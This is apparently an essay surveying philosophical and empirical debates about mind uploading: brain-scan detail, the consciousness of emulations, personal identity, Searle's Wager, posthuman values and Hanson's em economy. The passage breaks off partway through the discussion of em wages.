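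In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores memories. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of synapses, rather than molecular details. Yet most also thought that reading out a memory would at least sometimes require knowing the types and positions of individual molecules. The respondents did not agree on how detailed a scan must be.

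The survey also asked whether somebody could in theory emulate an animal from its preserved brain well enough to reproduce its long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 per cent with only general recordings from the same species, and 62 per cent with recordings from the same animal. Opinion may be more divided than these medians suggest, because answers to the easier question of decoding at least some memories from a preserved brain clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. Only 7 per cent of the invited conference-goers and 12 per cent of the invited memory specialists replied, though the invitation did not mention emulation.

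The median respondent was also 90 per cent confident that somebody will have emulated a human brain by 2200. That is hard to reconcile with a chance of perhaps 62 per cent that emulation is possible at all. Some respondents may have been thinking of a looser kind of emulation, or better methods than preserving and scanning a brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists now see human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", which fits the survey's forecast for 2200 better than its estimates of whether emulation is possible.

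Functionalists can answer the worry about detail by adding more detail to the emulation, because their view doesn't require the parts that matter to be whole neurons. If neuromodulators or single proteins matter, the emulation should include them. This reply works in principle, but it would be little use to people who hope to be uploaded if the emulation could never be built, and each finer level of detail makes building it harder. Emulating every molecule would take 10²⁵ times as much computation as emulating spiking neurons.

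Experiments could largely settle this. Researchers could emulate a small animal in great detail, remove one feature at a time, and see when its behaviour or memory goes wrong. A failed emulation would be less conclusive, since there might always be some finer detail left to try.

### Could anyone copy the state of a brain?

Even a perfect microscope might not capture everything about a brain. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether this could prevent anyone from copying a particular human brain and predicting its behavior. In practice, it would matter only if microscopic quantum states in the brain sometimes affected what a person does.

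Ordinary quantum randomness would not be a serious problem. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds, and a computer with a random-number generator can imitate them. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) considers what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is unpredictability to which nobody can reliably assign odds. He explores the idea that it might enter the brain through quantum states that trace back to the initial conditions of the universe. An outsider could not learn these states without disturbing them.

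Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is coherent and testable. He argues that we can imagine worlds that obey all known physics where brains can be copied and others where they can't, and that we don't know which kind we live in. He also distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for human in conversation. If the worry is correct, it threatens uploading but not human-level AI.

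Destroying the original would do little to avoid the problem, even though only one version would then exist. The theorem allows a quantum state to move from one place to another, but slicing a brain and photographing it loses its quantum states rather than moving them.

The better reply is that an upload may not need the brain's microscopic details. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the brain is full of noise and still passes from one meaningful state to another. A cup of coffee changes an enormous number of molecules in your brain without making you forget your name. If memory and character survive disturbances like this, an emulation could get those details wrong and still have the right memories and character, though whether it would be the same person is a separate question. This reply is strong for memory but weaker for choices, because it assumes that a random-number generator can imitate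 the noise. Aaronson asks whether all of the noise can be imitated this way.

Neuroscientists could test this picture by looking for quantum events that grow large enough to change whether a neuron fires. Aaronson accepts that the picture would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators. Proving it true would be much harder, because a brain that seemed unpredictable might just be one that nobody had yet learned to predict.

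Aaronson had earlier made a more general case for doubt in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post. He argued that the more distant a goal is, the more likely we are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He did not claim to know what might make uploading look foolish, but he argued that a lack of known objections counts for less when the project is a century away than when it is nearly finished.

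That is a good reason not to be certain, but it isn't a reason to think uploading is impossible. Surprises can also make things easier. Aaronson guessed in the post that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, which now looks far too long. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Aaronson was confusing not knowing how to build AI with knowing that it was difficult, and it is easy to make the same mistake about brains.

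### Would the emulation be conscious?

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) would say that an emulation felt nothing, even if it talked, remembered and joked exactly as the original person did. Their paper, *Position*, is about whether it would be wrong to unplug an AI that begs to go on existing, but the argument applies equally to an upload. They reject computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. They regard its main assumption, that a mind could run on many different materials, as debatable metaphysics that people mistake for scientific fact.

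Bekkers and Ciaunica begin with the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain how matter that feels nothing could be arranged into something that feels. They believe this can't be explained, so their "Biological Idealism" treats experience as fundamental and the physical world as how experience appears from outside. In their view, a separate conscious subject exists only where a living body continually maintains itself against decay.

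They distinguish two senses of "experience". One is the feel of things, such as the redness of red, which disappears under anaesthetic. The other is the process of living through events, which continues even in dreamless sleep. They compare the first to waves and the second to the pool of water in which the waves form. A premature baby has the pool although it cannot describe its feelings. They argue that a computer has neither pool nor waves, however well it describes feelings, because it does not keep itself alive.

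The weakest step is the one from life to consciousness. Every being we confidently regard as conscious is alive, but it also has a nervous system that processes information in complicated ways, so we can't tell from these cases which of the two matters. Bekkers and Ciaunica consider whether a machine might feel something without being alive, and answer that this would be so unlike our own experience that it would need another name. But someone deciding whether to upload wants to know whether she would feel anything afterwards, whatever it is called.

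Functionalists also have a positive argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in the 1990s. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals the neurons did, so you still behave normally and say that coffee smells as good as ever. If chips cannot support experience, your experience must either vanish suddenly when the surgeons replace some particular neuron, or fade while you keep insisting that nothing has changed. Functionalists find both possibilities very hard to believe.

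This is perhaps the best argument that an emulation would be conscious, but a determined opponent can resist it. Bekkers and Ciaunica could accept that experience fades as living tissue disappears, and say that the reports are by then only mimicry. An opponent might also doubt that a chip could do everything a living neuron does, which brings back the question of how much detail matters. The argument also concerns chips that physically replace neurons, so some people who accept it may hesitate over a program that represents all the neurons in one computer.

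Evidence is least likely to settle this dispute. Sandberg and Bostrom say that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. It would probably persuade many people who had befriended an upload. Yet Bekkers and Ciaunica would expect a perfect mimic to behave the same way, and they acknowledge that data alone cannot decide between metaphysical theories. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another of the McGovern researchers, also sees a practical problem, because no current theory of consciousness is good enough to make a measurement of it trustworthy, and a theory that worked for human brains might still fail for machines.

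## Would an uploaded person survive, and is it rational to try?

Even if engineers can emulate a brain faithfully and the emulation is conscious, someone considering uploading still has to ask whether they will be the person who wakes up in the computer. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of experience as Chalmers, but if somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. An exact likeness is therefore not enough for survival, and philosophers disagree about what else is required.

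### Three ways to upload

Destructive uploading, which many people expect to come first, involves slicing and scanning the brain. Optimists think the patient wakes up as software, while pessimists think she dies and the machine makes a replica.

Gradual uploading replaces a patient's neurons one at a time, perhaps with tiny robots that learn to imitate them. The patient could stay awake throughout, and it is natural to say that she survives.

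Nondestructive uploading needs a scanner that can record every synapse without harming the brain, and no such technology is in sight. If it worked, the patient would get up and go home, leaving a digital version behind. Most people at first think the digital version would be somebody else.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and would be happy to undergo it. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading too, but would hesitate before trying it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to upload, because researchers are working towards the destructive method, which involves slicing and scanning the brain, while the neuron-sized robots envisaged for gradual uploading are still a long way off.

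Philosophers in general are split too. On biological theories, a person lasts as long as her living brain or body does. On psychological theories, she lasts as long as her memories, beliefs and character carry on, with each stage causing the next. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent leaned towards saying that the traveller survives and 31 per cent that the traveller dies. The survey did not ask about uploading, but fewer philosophers would probably have said that an uploaded person survives, since the teletransporter's duplicate at least has a biological body.

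McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who preserve brains or study how to. They thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first for today's preserved patients, but even they were divided on whether it would be genuine revival. Chalmers points out that anyone who signs up for cryonics now has to take a view on this, because they may want to leave instructions about what to do with their brain.

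### If the original lives on

Chalmers sets out the pessimist's case with the example of a man called Dave. A clinic uploads Dave without harming his brain, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body, and it seems obvious that he also keeps Dave's friends and possessions, so DigiDave is not Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. The pessimist concludes that Dave does not survive destructive uploading either.

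One reply is that Dave is whichever later being is most closely connected with him. If both BioDave and DigiDave exist, Dave is BioDave, and if only DigiDave exists, Dave is DigiDave. This view allows Dave to survive destructive uploading, but it has the strange consequence that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to Dave's original brain. If a technician forgets to destroy the brain as planned, DigiDave is merely a copy, although he would have been Dave if the technician had remembered.

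Another reply is that both of them are Dave. But then they would have to be the same person, and they will soon be thinking different thoughts in different places.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best answer comes from Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate. Parfit considered a case in which surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into separate bodies and each half goes on working. The original person cannot be identical with both resulting people, but it would be odd to call this death, since nothing has gone wrong with either half. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, roughly psychological continuity, rather than identity. One person can stand in this relation to two later people. On this view, Dave could have everything that matters in survival in both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical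 with either.

Parfit may be right, but his view is hard to live by. If the clinic rang BioDave a week later and asked him to come back and be destroyed because he had a digital successor, he would surely refuse. A follower of Parfit could say that BioDave would lose a week of new memories, but BioDave would probably refuse after one minute too. According to *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011), even Parfit admitted some remaining doubt that he would survive teletransportation.

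### If the neurons go one at a time

The optimist's main argument starts from gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work. After 100 months none of the old brain is left. If the patient at the end of each month is the same person as the patient at the start of it, then the patient after 100 months is Dave, because identity is transitive (if a = b and b = c, then a = c). Anyone who denies this has to name a month in which Dave stopped existing. If the surgeons replace one neuron at a time instead, the objector has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill somebody.

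Arguments of this form can mislead. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does. An opponent can say that Dave gradually disappears in the same way. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, partly because the matter in our brains changes over the years and we don't think this is slowly killing us. Chalmers also notes that Dave, unlike a heap, seems to have a single stream of consciousness from the first operation to the last if he stays awake throughout, and takes this as very strong grounds for saying that he remains the same person.

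The surgeons could then speed up. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over a day or a minute. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which looks very much like destructive uploading. So the argument for gradual replacement, the safest method, also supports the method that worries people most.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, accepts that a person could survive slow uploading but not fast uploading. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who defend uploading, argue that speed cannot matter because there is no plausible rate at which a person would suddenly fail to survive. They estimate that uploading 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's parts over many years, you still have the same car, but if it throws every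 part away overnight and builds the same model out of new ones, you have a different car.

Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which the earlier states of a lasting thing bring about its later ones. A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it belongs to the thing. In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to settle in. After ten units, 97 parts are original or settled if one part is replaced per unit, but only 70 are if ten are replaced per unit. If all 100 are replaced at once, none are original or settled, and nothing remains of the old object to produce the new one's next state.

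A believer in psychological continuity can object that a scan also lets the old brain shape the new one, by a different route. Weber's argument assumes that people persist roughly as cars do, by keeping the same hardware going, which is the point in dispute. There must also be some range of speeds at which it is unclear whether Dave survives, and that is harder to accept about a person than about a car. But Weber claims only that it is reasonable to choose the gradual method over the scanner, which seems right.

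Uploading may be able to preserve consciousness without replacing neurons one by one. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes a proposal by a researcher named Watanabe to join a living half of the brain to an artificial half through an artificial corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that normally connects the two halves. The patient's consciousness might then spread across both. But if the artificial halves later ran on their own, the result would be much like Parfit's divided brain, with the same doubts about who had survived.

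### Is a person a pattern?

Patternists believe that a person is a pattern of information and would survive uploading if the pattern were preserved. They argue that uploading changes only what the pattern is made of, and our bodies change their atoms all the time. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988), "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." Kurzweil similarly identifies a person with a pattern of matter and energy rather than any particular set of particles.

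The physicist Mark Gubrud, writing for a blog of the magazine *The New Atlantis*, regards the belief that a person could survive uploading as belief in the soul under another name. Transhumanists usually say that they believe in nothing supernatural, but they speak of "transferring" a mind, as if something left the brain and arrived in the computer. Gubrud argues that nothing does, because the machine only measures the brain and makes a copy, and in any plausible version it takes the brain apart to do so. He sees "pattern", "process" and "essence" as stand-ins for the soul. Some transhumanists agree that uploading would not preserve a person's identity. Gubrud reports that the philosopher Patrick Hopkins argued this at a transhumanist conference, although he "would love to be uploaded".

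Gubrud also attacks Moravec's version of gradual replacement, in which a robot surgeon works through the brain and the patient should feel no difference. He says that feeling no difference is no evidence that the patient has survived, because you would also feel no difference if a bomb destroyed your brain faster than nerve signals travel.

Gubrud is right about the word "transfer", and patternists should give it up, but their view doesn't depend on it. An essay from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes whole brain emulation, holds that identity is an abstract type that was never inside the brain, so it doesn't have to move. Walker develops the same idea with *Hamlet*. Shakespeare's manuscript is lost, but the play survives because the manuscript was only one token (a physical instance) of a type that has many others. In Walker's view a person is both a type and a token, so destructive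 uploading ends the token but preserves the type, and a thousand uploads would be a thousand tokens of one person.

This describes the situation well but doesn't show what a dying person should hope for. A playwright may be content if the play survives, but someone who fears death usually fears that her own experience will stop, which sounds like a worry about the token.

Walker uses a thought experiment to try to show that we care about the type. In less than twelve hours, you will have a stroke that ruins your memory and dulls your intelligence. Aliens offer to make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of you may live. Most people Walker asked preferred that the replica live, even though they were told to choose selfishly and not for their family's sake. But most of the students and friends Walker asked about the teletransporter would not step into it just to save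 three weeks in a spaceship. Walker concludes that losing the token is a real loss, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. These polls were informal, and the people who chose the replica may have been thinking of what they would leave behind, despite the instructions. Still, if Walker is right, a person could accept that she would lose something by uploading and sensibly do it anyway.

### Searle's Wager

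Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, sets the metaphysics aside and asks whether a prudent person would take the chance. Agar calls the argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who held that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and so cannot think. The model is Pascal's Wager, which says that it is prudent to believe in God because the reward, if God exists, is infinite. Agar assumes that uploading destroys the original brain, which gives four outcomes:

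| | The machine mind is you | The machine mind is nobody |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with any enhancements your brain can survive, but miss the greater ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and have avoided death |
| You upload | You live, free of disease and with a vastly greater intellect | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

The argument does not require Searle to be right. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that computers can think. That is enough to defend the view vigorously in a debate, but it leaves a 20 per cent chance that uploading kills you. Agar argues that even a smaller risk would make uploading irrational.

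Let p be your chance of surviving the upload, U the years you would then have, and B the years you can expect if you refuse. If death counts as zero, uploading gives you p × U years on average, so uploading is rational when p × U is greater than B. This simplifies the formula in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

Suppose uploading offers a 50% chance of living another 1,000 years, which is 500 years on average. A patient with one year left should upload, because she would give up one year for an expected 500. She should do so at any chance of survival above one in a thousand. Someone whom medicine could keep alive in her biological body for 1,000 years should refuse, because she would give up 1,000 years for an expected 500. No chance of survival would be high enough to justify uploading in her case unless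 uploaded years are better than biological ones.

An even chance of survival is not too pessimistic an estimate. Agar's table allows for an upload that isn't conscious, but a conscious upload might also be a different person. If you are 80 per cent sure that the upload would be conscious, and 60 per cent sure that a conscious upload would be you, your chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, and the risk of a bad scan lowers it further.

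Agar expects people who could upload to be more like the second person than the first. He bases this on a forecast by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey that medicine may reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Agar takes no position on de Grey's date. He argues only that this point should come before uploading, which requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to turn all of it into computation.

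Agar also argues that the extra rewards of uploading are worth less than they appear. Most people would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Likewise, someone who is already healthy, clever and likely to live for centuries may not care much about becoming a million times cleverer. She might even dread it if it could make her stop caring about her children.

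### How well does the wager stand up?

Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected to the version in Agar's 2010 book, where Agar wrote that a probability above zero "is all that the Wager requires". Levy replied that too many actions might kill us for such a rule to guide anyone. Danaher explains in a post on the IEET website that the rule would forbid both crossing the road and getting the brain implants that Agar accepts.

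Agar conceded the point. He now argues that the risk is large enough to matter, because when well-informed people disagree with you in good faith, you should take seriously that they may be right. He imagines an all-knowing being offering you a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but wouldn't bet his life on it. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014), Danaher objects that this merely restates the wager. The example also favours refusal because the prize is so small. If the prize were another 1,000 years of life, a dying philosopher might well accept.

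Agar claims that, compared with staying as you are, death is much worse and successful uploading is not much better. Danaher had wondered earlier whether these two claims are always enough to make uploading irrational, and a simple case shows that they are not. Say that biological life is worth 100, life as an upload 105 and death nothing. If the chance of surviving is 99 per cent, uploading is worth 103.95 and is the better choice. At Agar's 80 per cent, life as an upload would have to be worth more than 125 for uploading to be worth choosing. So the wager depends on how large the risk is compared with the gain, and Agar doesn't measure either.

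Levy thinks the risk is probably lower than Agar supposes. The risk might well be higher for a destructive scan. Nearly a third of the philosophers in the 2009 survey leaned towards the view that even teletransportation is death, and a cautious person could reasonably take that as a warning.

Levy's argument about the size of the gain is stronger. People who have already enhanced themselves may find further enhancement much more attractive than we do, just as a billionaire values a million dollars differently than most people do. Agar answers that we cannot adopt their point of view in advance. But the enhanced people will be the ones deciding, and they will already have that point of view.

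Agar admits that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer, but he expects few such people to face the choice, because life extension should come first. Danaher replies that the likely order of inventions doesn't help a patient who is already dying when uploading becomes available. The treatments that should have saved her don't exist or don't work in her case. She could try a therapy that might keep her alive until a better one appears, but a few more months may be worth less to her than a fair chance of living for centuries. The exception probably covers more people than Agar expects, because even after life extension arrived, some people would have diseases that nobody could yet treat and others might be unable to pay.

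Even so, some dying people have more to lose than others. Someone who has doctors preserve her brain just after death gives up almost nothing by letting others upload it later, though the delay may damage the brain. Someone who wants a scan while her brain is still healthy may have to give up good years, and with an illness such as dementia, she might have to choose early. She would have to weigh those years against a chance of survival that nobody can calculate with confidence.

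Waiting for other people to go first would not help much. Agar points out that uploads would insist they were conscious whether or not they were, and presumably they would also insist they were the same people as before. A nondestructive scan would remove the danger, but the person scanned would still grow old and die. Only someone who agreed with Parfit, or thought of herself as a type, could take much comfort from the copy.

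### Would people choose to upload?

Kurzweil forecasts that people will replace more and more of their neurons with better electronics until they have fully uploaded. Gubrud cites Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that humans will merge with technology voluntarily, leaving hardly any of our kind by 2100. Because this forecast depends on what people choose, a good reason to refuse uploading is also a reason to doubt the forecast. Agar expects people to accept electronic parts for functions such as processing vision, but not to replace the parts responsible for conscious thought. The transhumanist David Pearce calls Kurzweil's voluntary mass exit "sociologically implausible to say the least".

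The surveys of transhumanists are consistent with Agar's view. The 78 per cent who would consider uploading were asked about it as a last resort, and Agar agrees that it may be rational in that case. Respondents were not asked whether they would give up a healthy body that could last for centuries.

People might upload anyway. Agar acknowledges that people do many irrational things. If their brains were replaced gradually, they might also never face a single big decision. A man might accept one implant after a stroke, another when his memory began to fail, and more over the following decades, until most of his thinking was electronic. Agar grants that the decisive moment could be too vague to identify. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave just as they always did, the belief that the process kills people will seem "faintly ridiculous".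 Uploading could then become popular even if it did kill people.

A few volunteers, such as dying patients or reckless people, could be enough to produce a world full of uploads, because software is easy to copy. The wager is therefore a much stronger objection to Kurzweil's claim that nearly everyone will upload than to the claim that uploads will exist.

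## Would posthuman life be better than human life?

Suppose a woman is uploaded to a computer and remains the same person. She is not necessarily posthuman yet, because at first she might have the same memory, intelligence and moods as before, and only be free of disease. Whether she should be glad depends on what she could become and on the society she would live in. Philosophers have written mostly about what she could become, although the society she lives in could easily settle the question.

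### More of what people already want

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) considers three capacities, any one of which could make someone posthuman: healthspan (how long someone stays healthy and active), cognition, and emotion, which includes enjoying life and responding appropriately to events and other people. He argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society.

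The case for posthuman life starts from what people already want. They fit air bags in cars, demand higher pay for dangerous work, and spend heavily on medicine and schools. Those who have the most of a good thing also tend to want more of it, and they should know best what it is worth. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for a shorter life in excellent health. He also thinks gifted musicians work harder than other people to improve. If having more of these goods is still worthwhile at the top of the human range, it would be odd for the benefit to stop exactly there.

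This argument works best for health. A fit 90-year-old can want another year of life without changing her values, and it is hard to see why she should feel differently at 123, a year older than anyone is known to have lived. Yet in one survey only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, although 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. Bostrom concludes that stated preferences about lifespan are unreliable, which is fair, but the same caution applies to the hospital patients.

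The case for greater cognition is weaker. Bostrom says his evidence is anecdotal, and that talented people may be talented partly because they always wanted to be. He thinks intelligence, unlike money, does not lose value as people get more of it, at least within the human range. As the last section described, Agar expects a healthy and clever person to care much less about becoming a million times cleverer. Neither has evidence about intelligence beyond the human range.

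Bostrom's argument about emotion comes close to assuming its conclusion. He defines a posthuman emotional capacity as one "much more excellent" than any human could achieve unaided, so having it is an improvement by definition. He needs to show that such emotions are possible. He compares us to children who cannot understand why adults fuss about romantic love. We may be in that position, but we have no posthumans to observe or question, as children can with adults who have been in love.

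Bostrom also imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains something valuable. In the same way, the range of possible posthuman lives is much larger than the range of human ones, so it would be surprising if humans already had all the best ones. This is hard to deny, since Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good. But so large a range probably contains some terrible lives too, and someone deciding whether to become posthuman would want to know which kind they were likely to get.

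### The reversal test

Some people think that even a safe way of making everyone cleverer would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect many of them of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. To study this bias, researchers in California asked two groups of electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60 per cent chose to keep their service, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 per cent chose to keep theirs.

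One way to test an objection to enhancement is to ask about a change in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks that higher intelligence would be bad for society should consider whether lower intelligence would be good for it. If she says no, she believes that the present level is better than those just above and below it. Few possible levels can be better than both of their neighbours, so she should explain why the present one is. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying this test. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but said it would not favour shorter ones, and did not pursue the question further.

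Sometimes there is a good explanation. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Bostrom and Ord accept that as a reason to leave height alone. They also allow that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should have less control over their children's traits, and he seems to think they already have too much.

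A second version deals with the drawbacks of change. In it, poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, so everyone takes a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people are about to become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy when there was no poison in the water, so it is hard to say that doing so would have been bad.

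The reversal test is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a slightly cleverer population would be worse, but it shows much less about posthumans. Someone in a room at 18°C may agree that 17°C would be worse and 19°C better, but this doesn't show that 60°C would be better. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test gives a less definite result for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Clarke (2020) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

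They do suggest a way to argue for large changes. Through a series of poisonings, each followed by a compensating therapy and then a recovery, people could become far more intelligent than anyone is today. An opponent has to say at which stage they should have stopped. This resembles the argument for replacing a brain one neuron at a time, and it has a similar weakness, since someone who turned up the heating one degree at a time would also reach a point where she should stop. She would notice that she was too hot, but people whose minds had changed at every stage might no longer care about what they had lost.

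### Do human values only suit humans?

Agar makes this worry the centre of *Humanity's End* (2010), the book that also contains the first version of Searle's Wager. He welcomes moderate enhancement, up to about the level of the most capable humans, and rejects anything far beyond it. His reason is species-relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. In *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), Danaher sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

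1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what does not.
2. What is valuable to one species may have no value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose lives lack value by human standards.
5. So humans should not pursue it.

(Hughes has reused Agar's argument against machine minds.)

For the last step, from what may happen to what people should do, Agar relies on the precautionary principle, which says roughly that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be reason enough to hold back. Danaher replies that the principle is only a template until somebody specifies which outcomes count as bad enough, how strong the evidence must be, and what people should do in response. Caution can also favour enhancement. Bostrom and Ord point out that more intelligent people might be better at stopping a pandemic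 or noticing a danger that nobody has yet thought of.

The third step depends on what "human" means. Agar uses the biologist's definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts this because people who had stopped ageing could still have children with people who hadn't. An upload without a biological body could not breed with anyone, so on this definition she would stop being human as soon as she was uploaded, even if she loved and disliked the same things as before. Whether someone is still human in this sense may therefore not show how much her values have changed.

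Blackford also doubts that humans share enough values to support the argument. The values they do share may include a dislike of their own limits, in which case wanting to become posthuman might reflect human values. He concludes that Agar's case depends little on species-relativism. For example, Agar objects that radical life extension might make people more afraid of death, weaken their attachment to those they love, or threaten their identity, but any of these could happen to someone who was still human.

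Still, a mother has to use the values she has now to decide whether to be enhanced. If enhancement would end her interest in her children, the prospect of being delighted with her life afterwards should not reassure her. Bostrom imagines a similar case, in which Mr Bloggs's deepest commitment is to his wife, who badly wants him not to become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might then be bad for Mr Bloggs, but he thinks most people have no such commitment. He adds that children change enormously as they grow up, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them.

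The comparison with growing up shows that a large change of values need not be a loss, but not that becoming posthuman would be the same kind of change. Adults approve of growing up by adult standards, and they have seen how it usually turns out, while nobody has seen how a posthuman turns out. Comparing humans to children and posthumans to adults also assumes that posthumans would be wiser than us, not merely different.

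Blackford takes a middle position, arguing that we can choose only by our present values, but that these include some willingness to let our values change. This willingness helps with familiar choices, but much less with a change as dramatic as radical enhancement. He therefore sees some reason to proceed in small steps, even for people who like the end result.

The Erasmus Lecture "Evaluating the posthuman future" is more pessimistic and describes the question as nearly impossible to assess. That seems right for lives built around emotions no human has felt, but it is too strong for a life that differs from ours mainly in being free of dementia and cancer. Not knowing whether posthuman life would be better is no more a reason to refuse enhancement than to accept it, though it is a reason to prefer changes that people can undo. An upload could in principle keep a copy of her earlier self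 to go back to, but she could not be sure beforehand that her enhanced self would want to go back.

### Who should decide?

If people cannot agree on whether posthuman life would be good, one solution is to let each person choose. In *Morphological Freedom*, an essay based on a 2001 talk, Sandberg (2013) argues for a right to modify one's own body. He starts from the rights to life and to seek happiness. People have different ideas of happiness, so they need freedom to pursue it in their own ways. That freedom is of little use if others control their bodies, so they also need a right to their own bodies. Some may need a different body to be happy, so that right must include the right to change it. Sandberg also holds that freedom of thought implies freedom to alter the brain, since thinking depends on the brain.

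This is a negative right, so others may not stop you from turning your skin green, but they don't have to help you do it. It also protects people who want to stay as they are, which Sandberg considers perhaps the most compelling reason to accept it. He imagines an official in a national health service who wants to save money by making disabled people accept cures. Some would be delighted, but others have made the disability part of who they are, and a right only to change would not protect them.

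Sandberg's argument is strong on who should decide, and it doesn't try to show that any particular change would be good. It is weaker on how those decisions affect everyone else. He says that other people's needs can never override the right to modify oneself, but a critic who fears the social effects of enhancement won't accept that as a premise. He answers one such fear, that enhancement would divide rich from poor, by pointing out that technologies usually get cheaper and spread within a generation. That may be true of a gene therapy, but it is less reassuring if the first people to take it gain a lasting advantage.

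Consent is also a problem. Sandberg confines the argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case. But uploads might be able to edit their motives as easily as their memories, so such changes could be the norm for them. If nobody can imagine what an advanced posthuman life is like, it is also unclear how anyone could give informed consent to it, except perhaps one small step at a time.

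### What would a copy earn?

Bostrom assumes, but says he does not predict, that posthumans would live in a society that suited them about as well as ours suits us. The economist Robin Hanson predicts a much less inviting future in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects that once whole brain emulations, or "ems", exist and anyone can copy them cheaply, competition will push wages down towards the cost of running one more copy.

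Suppose that human accountants earn $50 an hour, and that the computer and electricity needed to run an emulated accountant cost $2 an hour. Anyone who hires out a copy at $50 makes a profit of $48, so other people make copies too. To find work for them all, they have to accept less. With invented figures for how many accountants employers would hire at each wage, the market might look like this:

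| Wage per hour | Copies hired | Total wages per hour | Total running costs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| $10 | 5,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $2 | 25,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

At a wage of $10 an hour, making another copy of an uploaded worker is still profitable. At $2 it no longer is, so the wage settles there. By then, a human accountant who needs $15 an hour for food and rent has lost her job. If computers become cheaper, the wage falls again.

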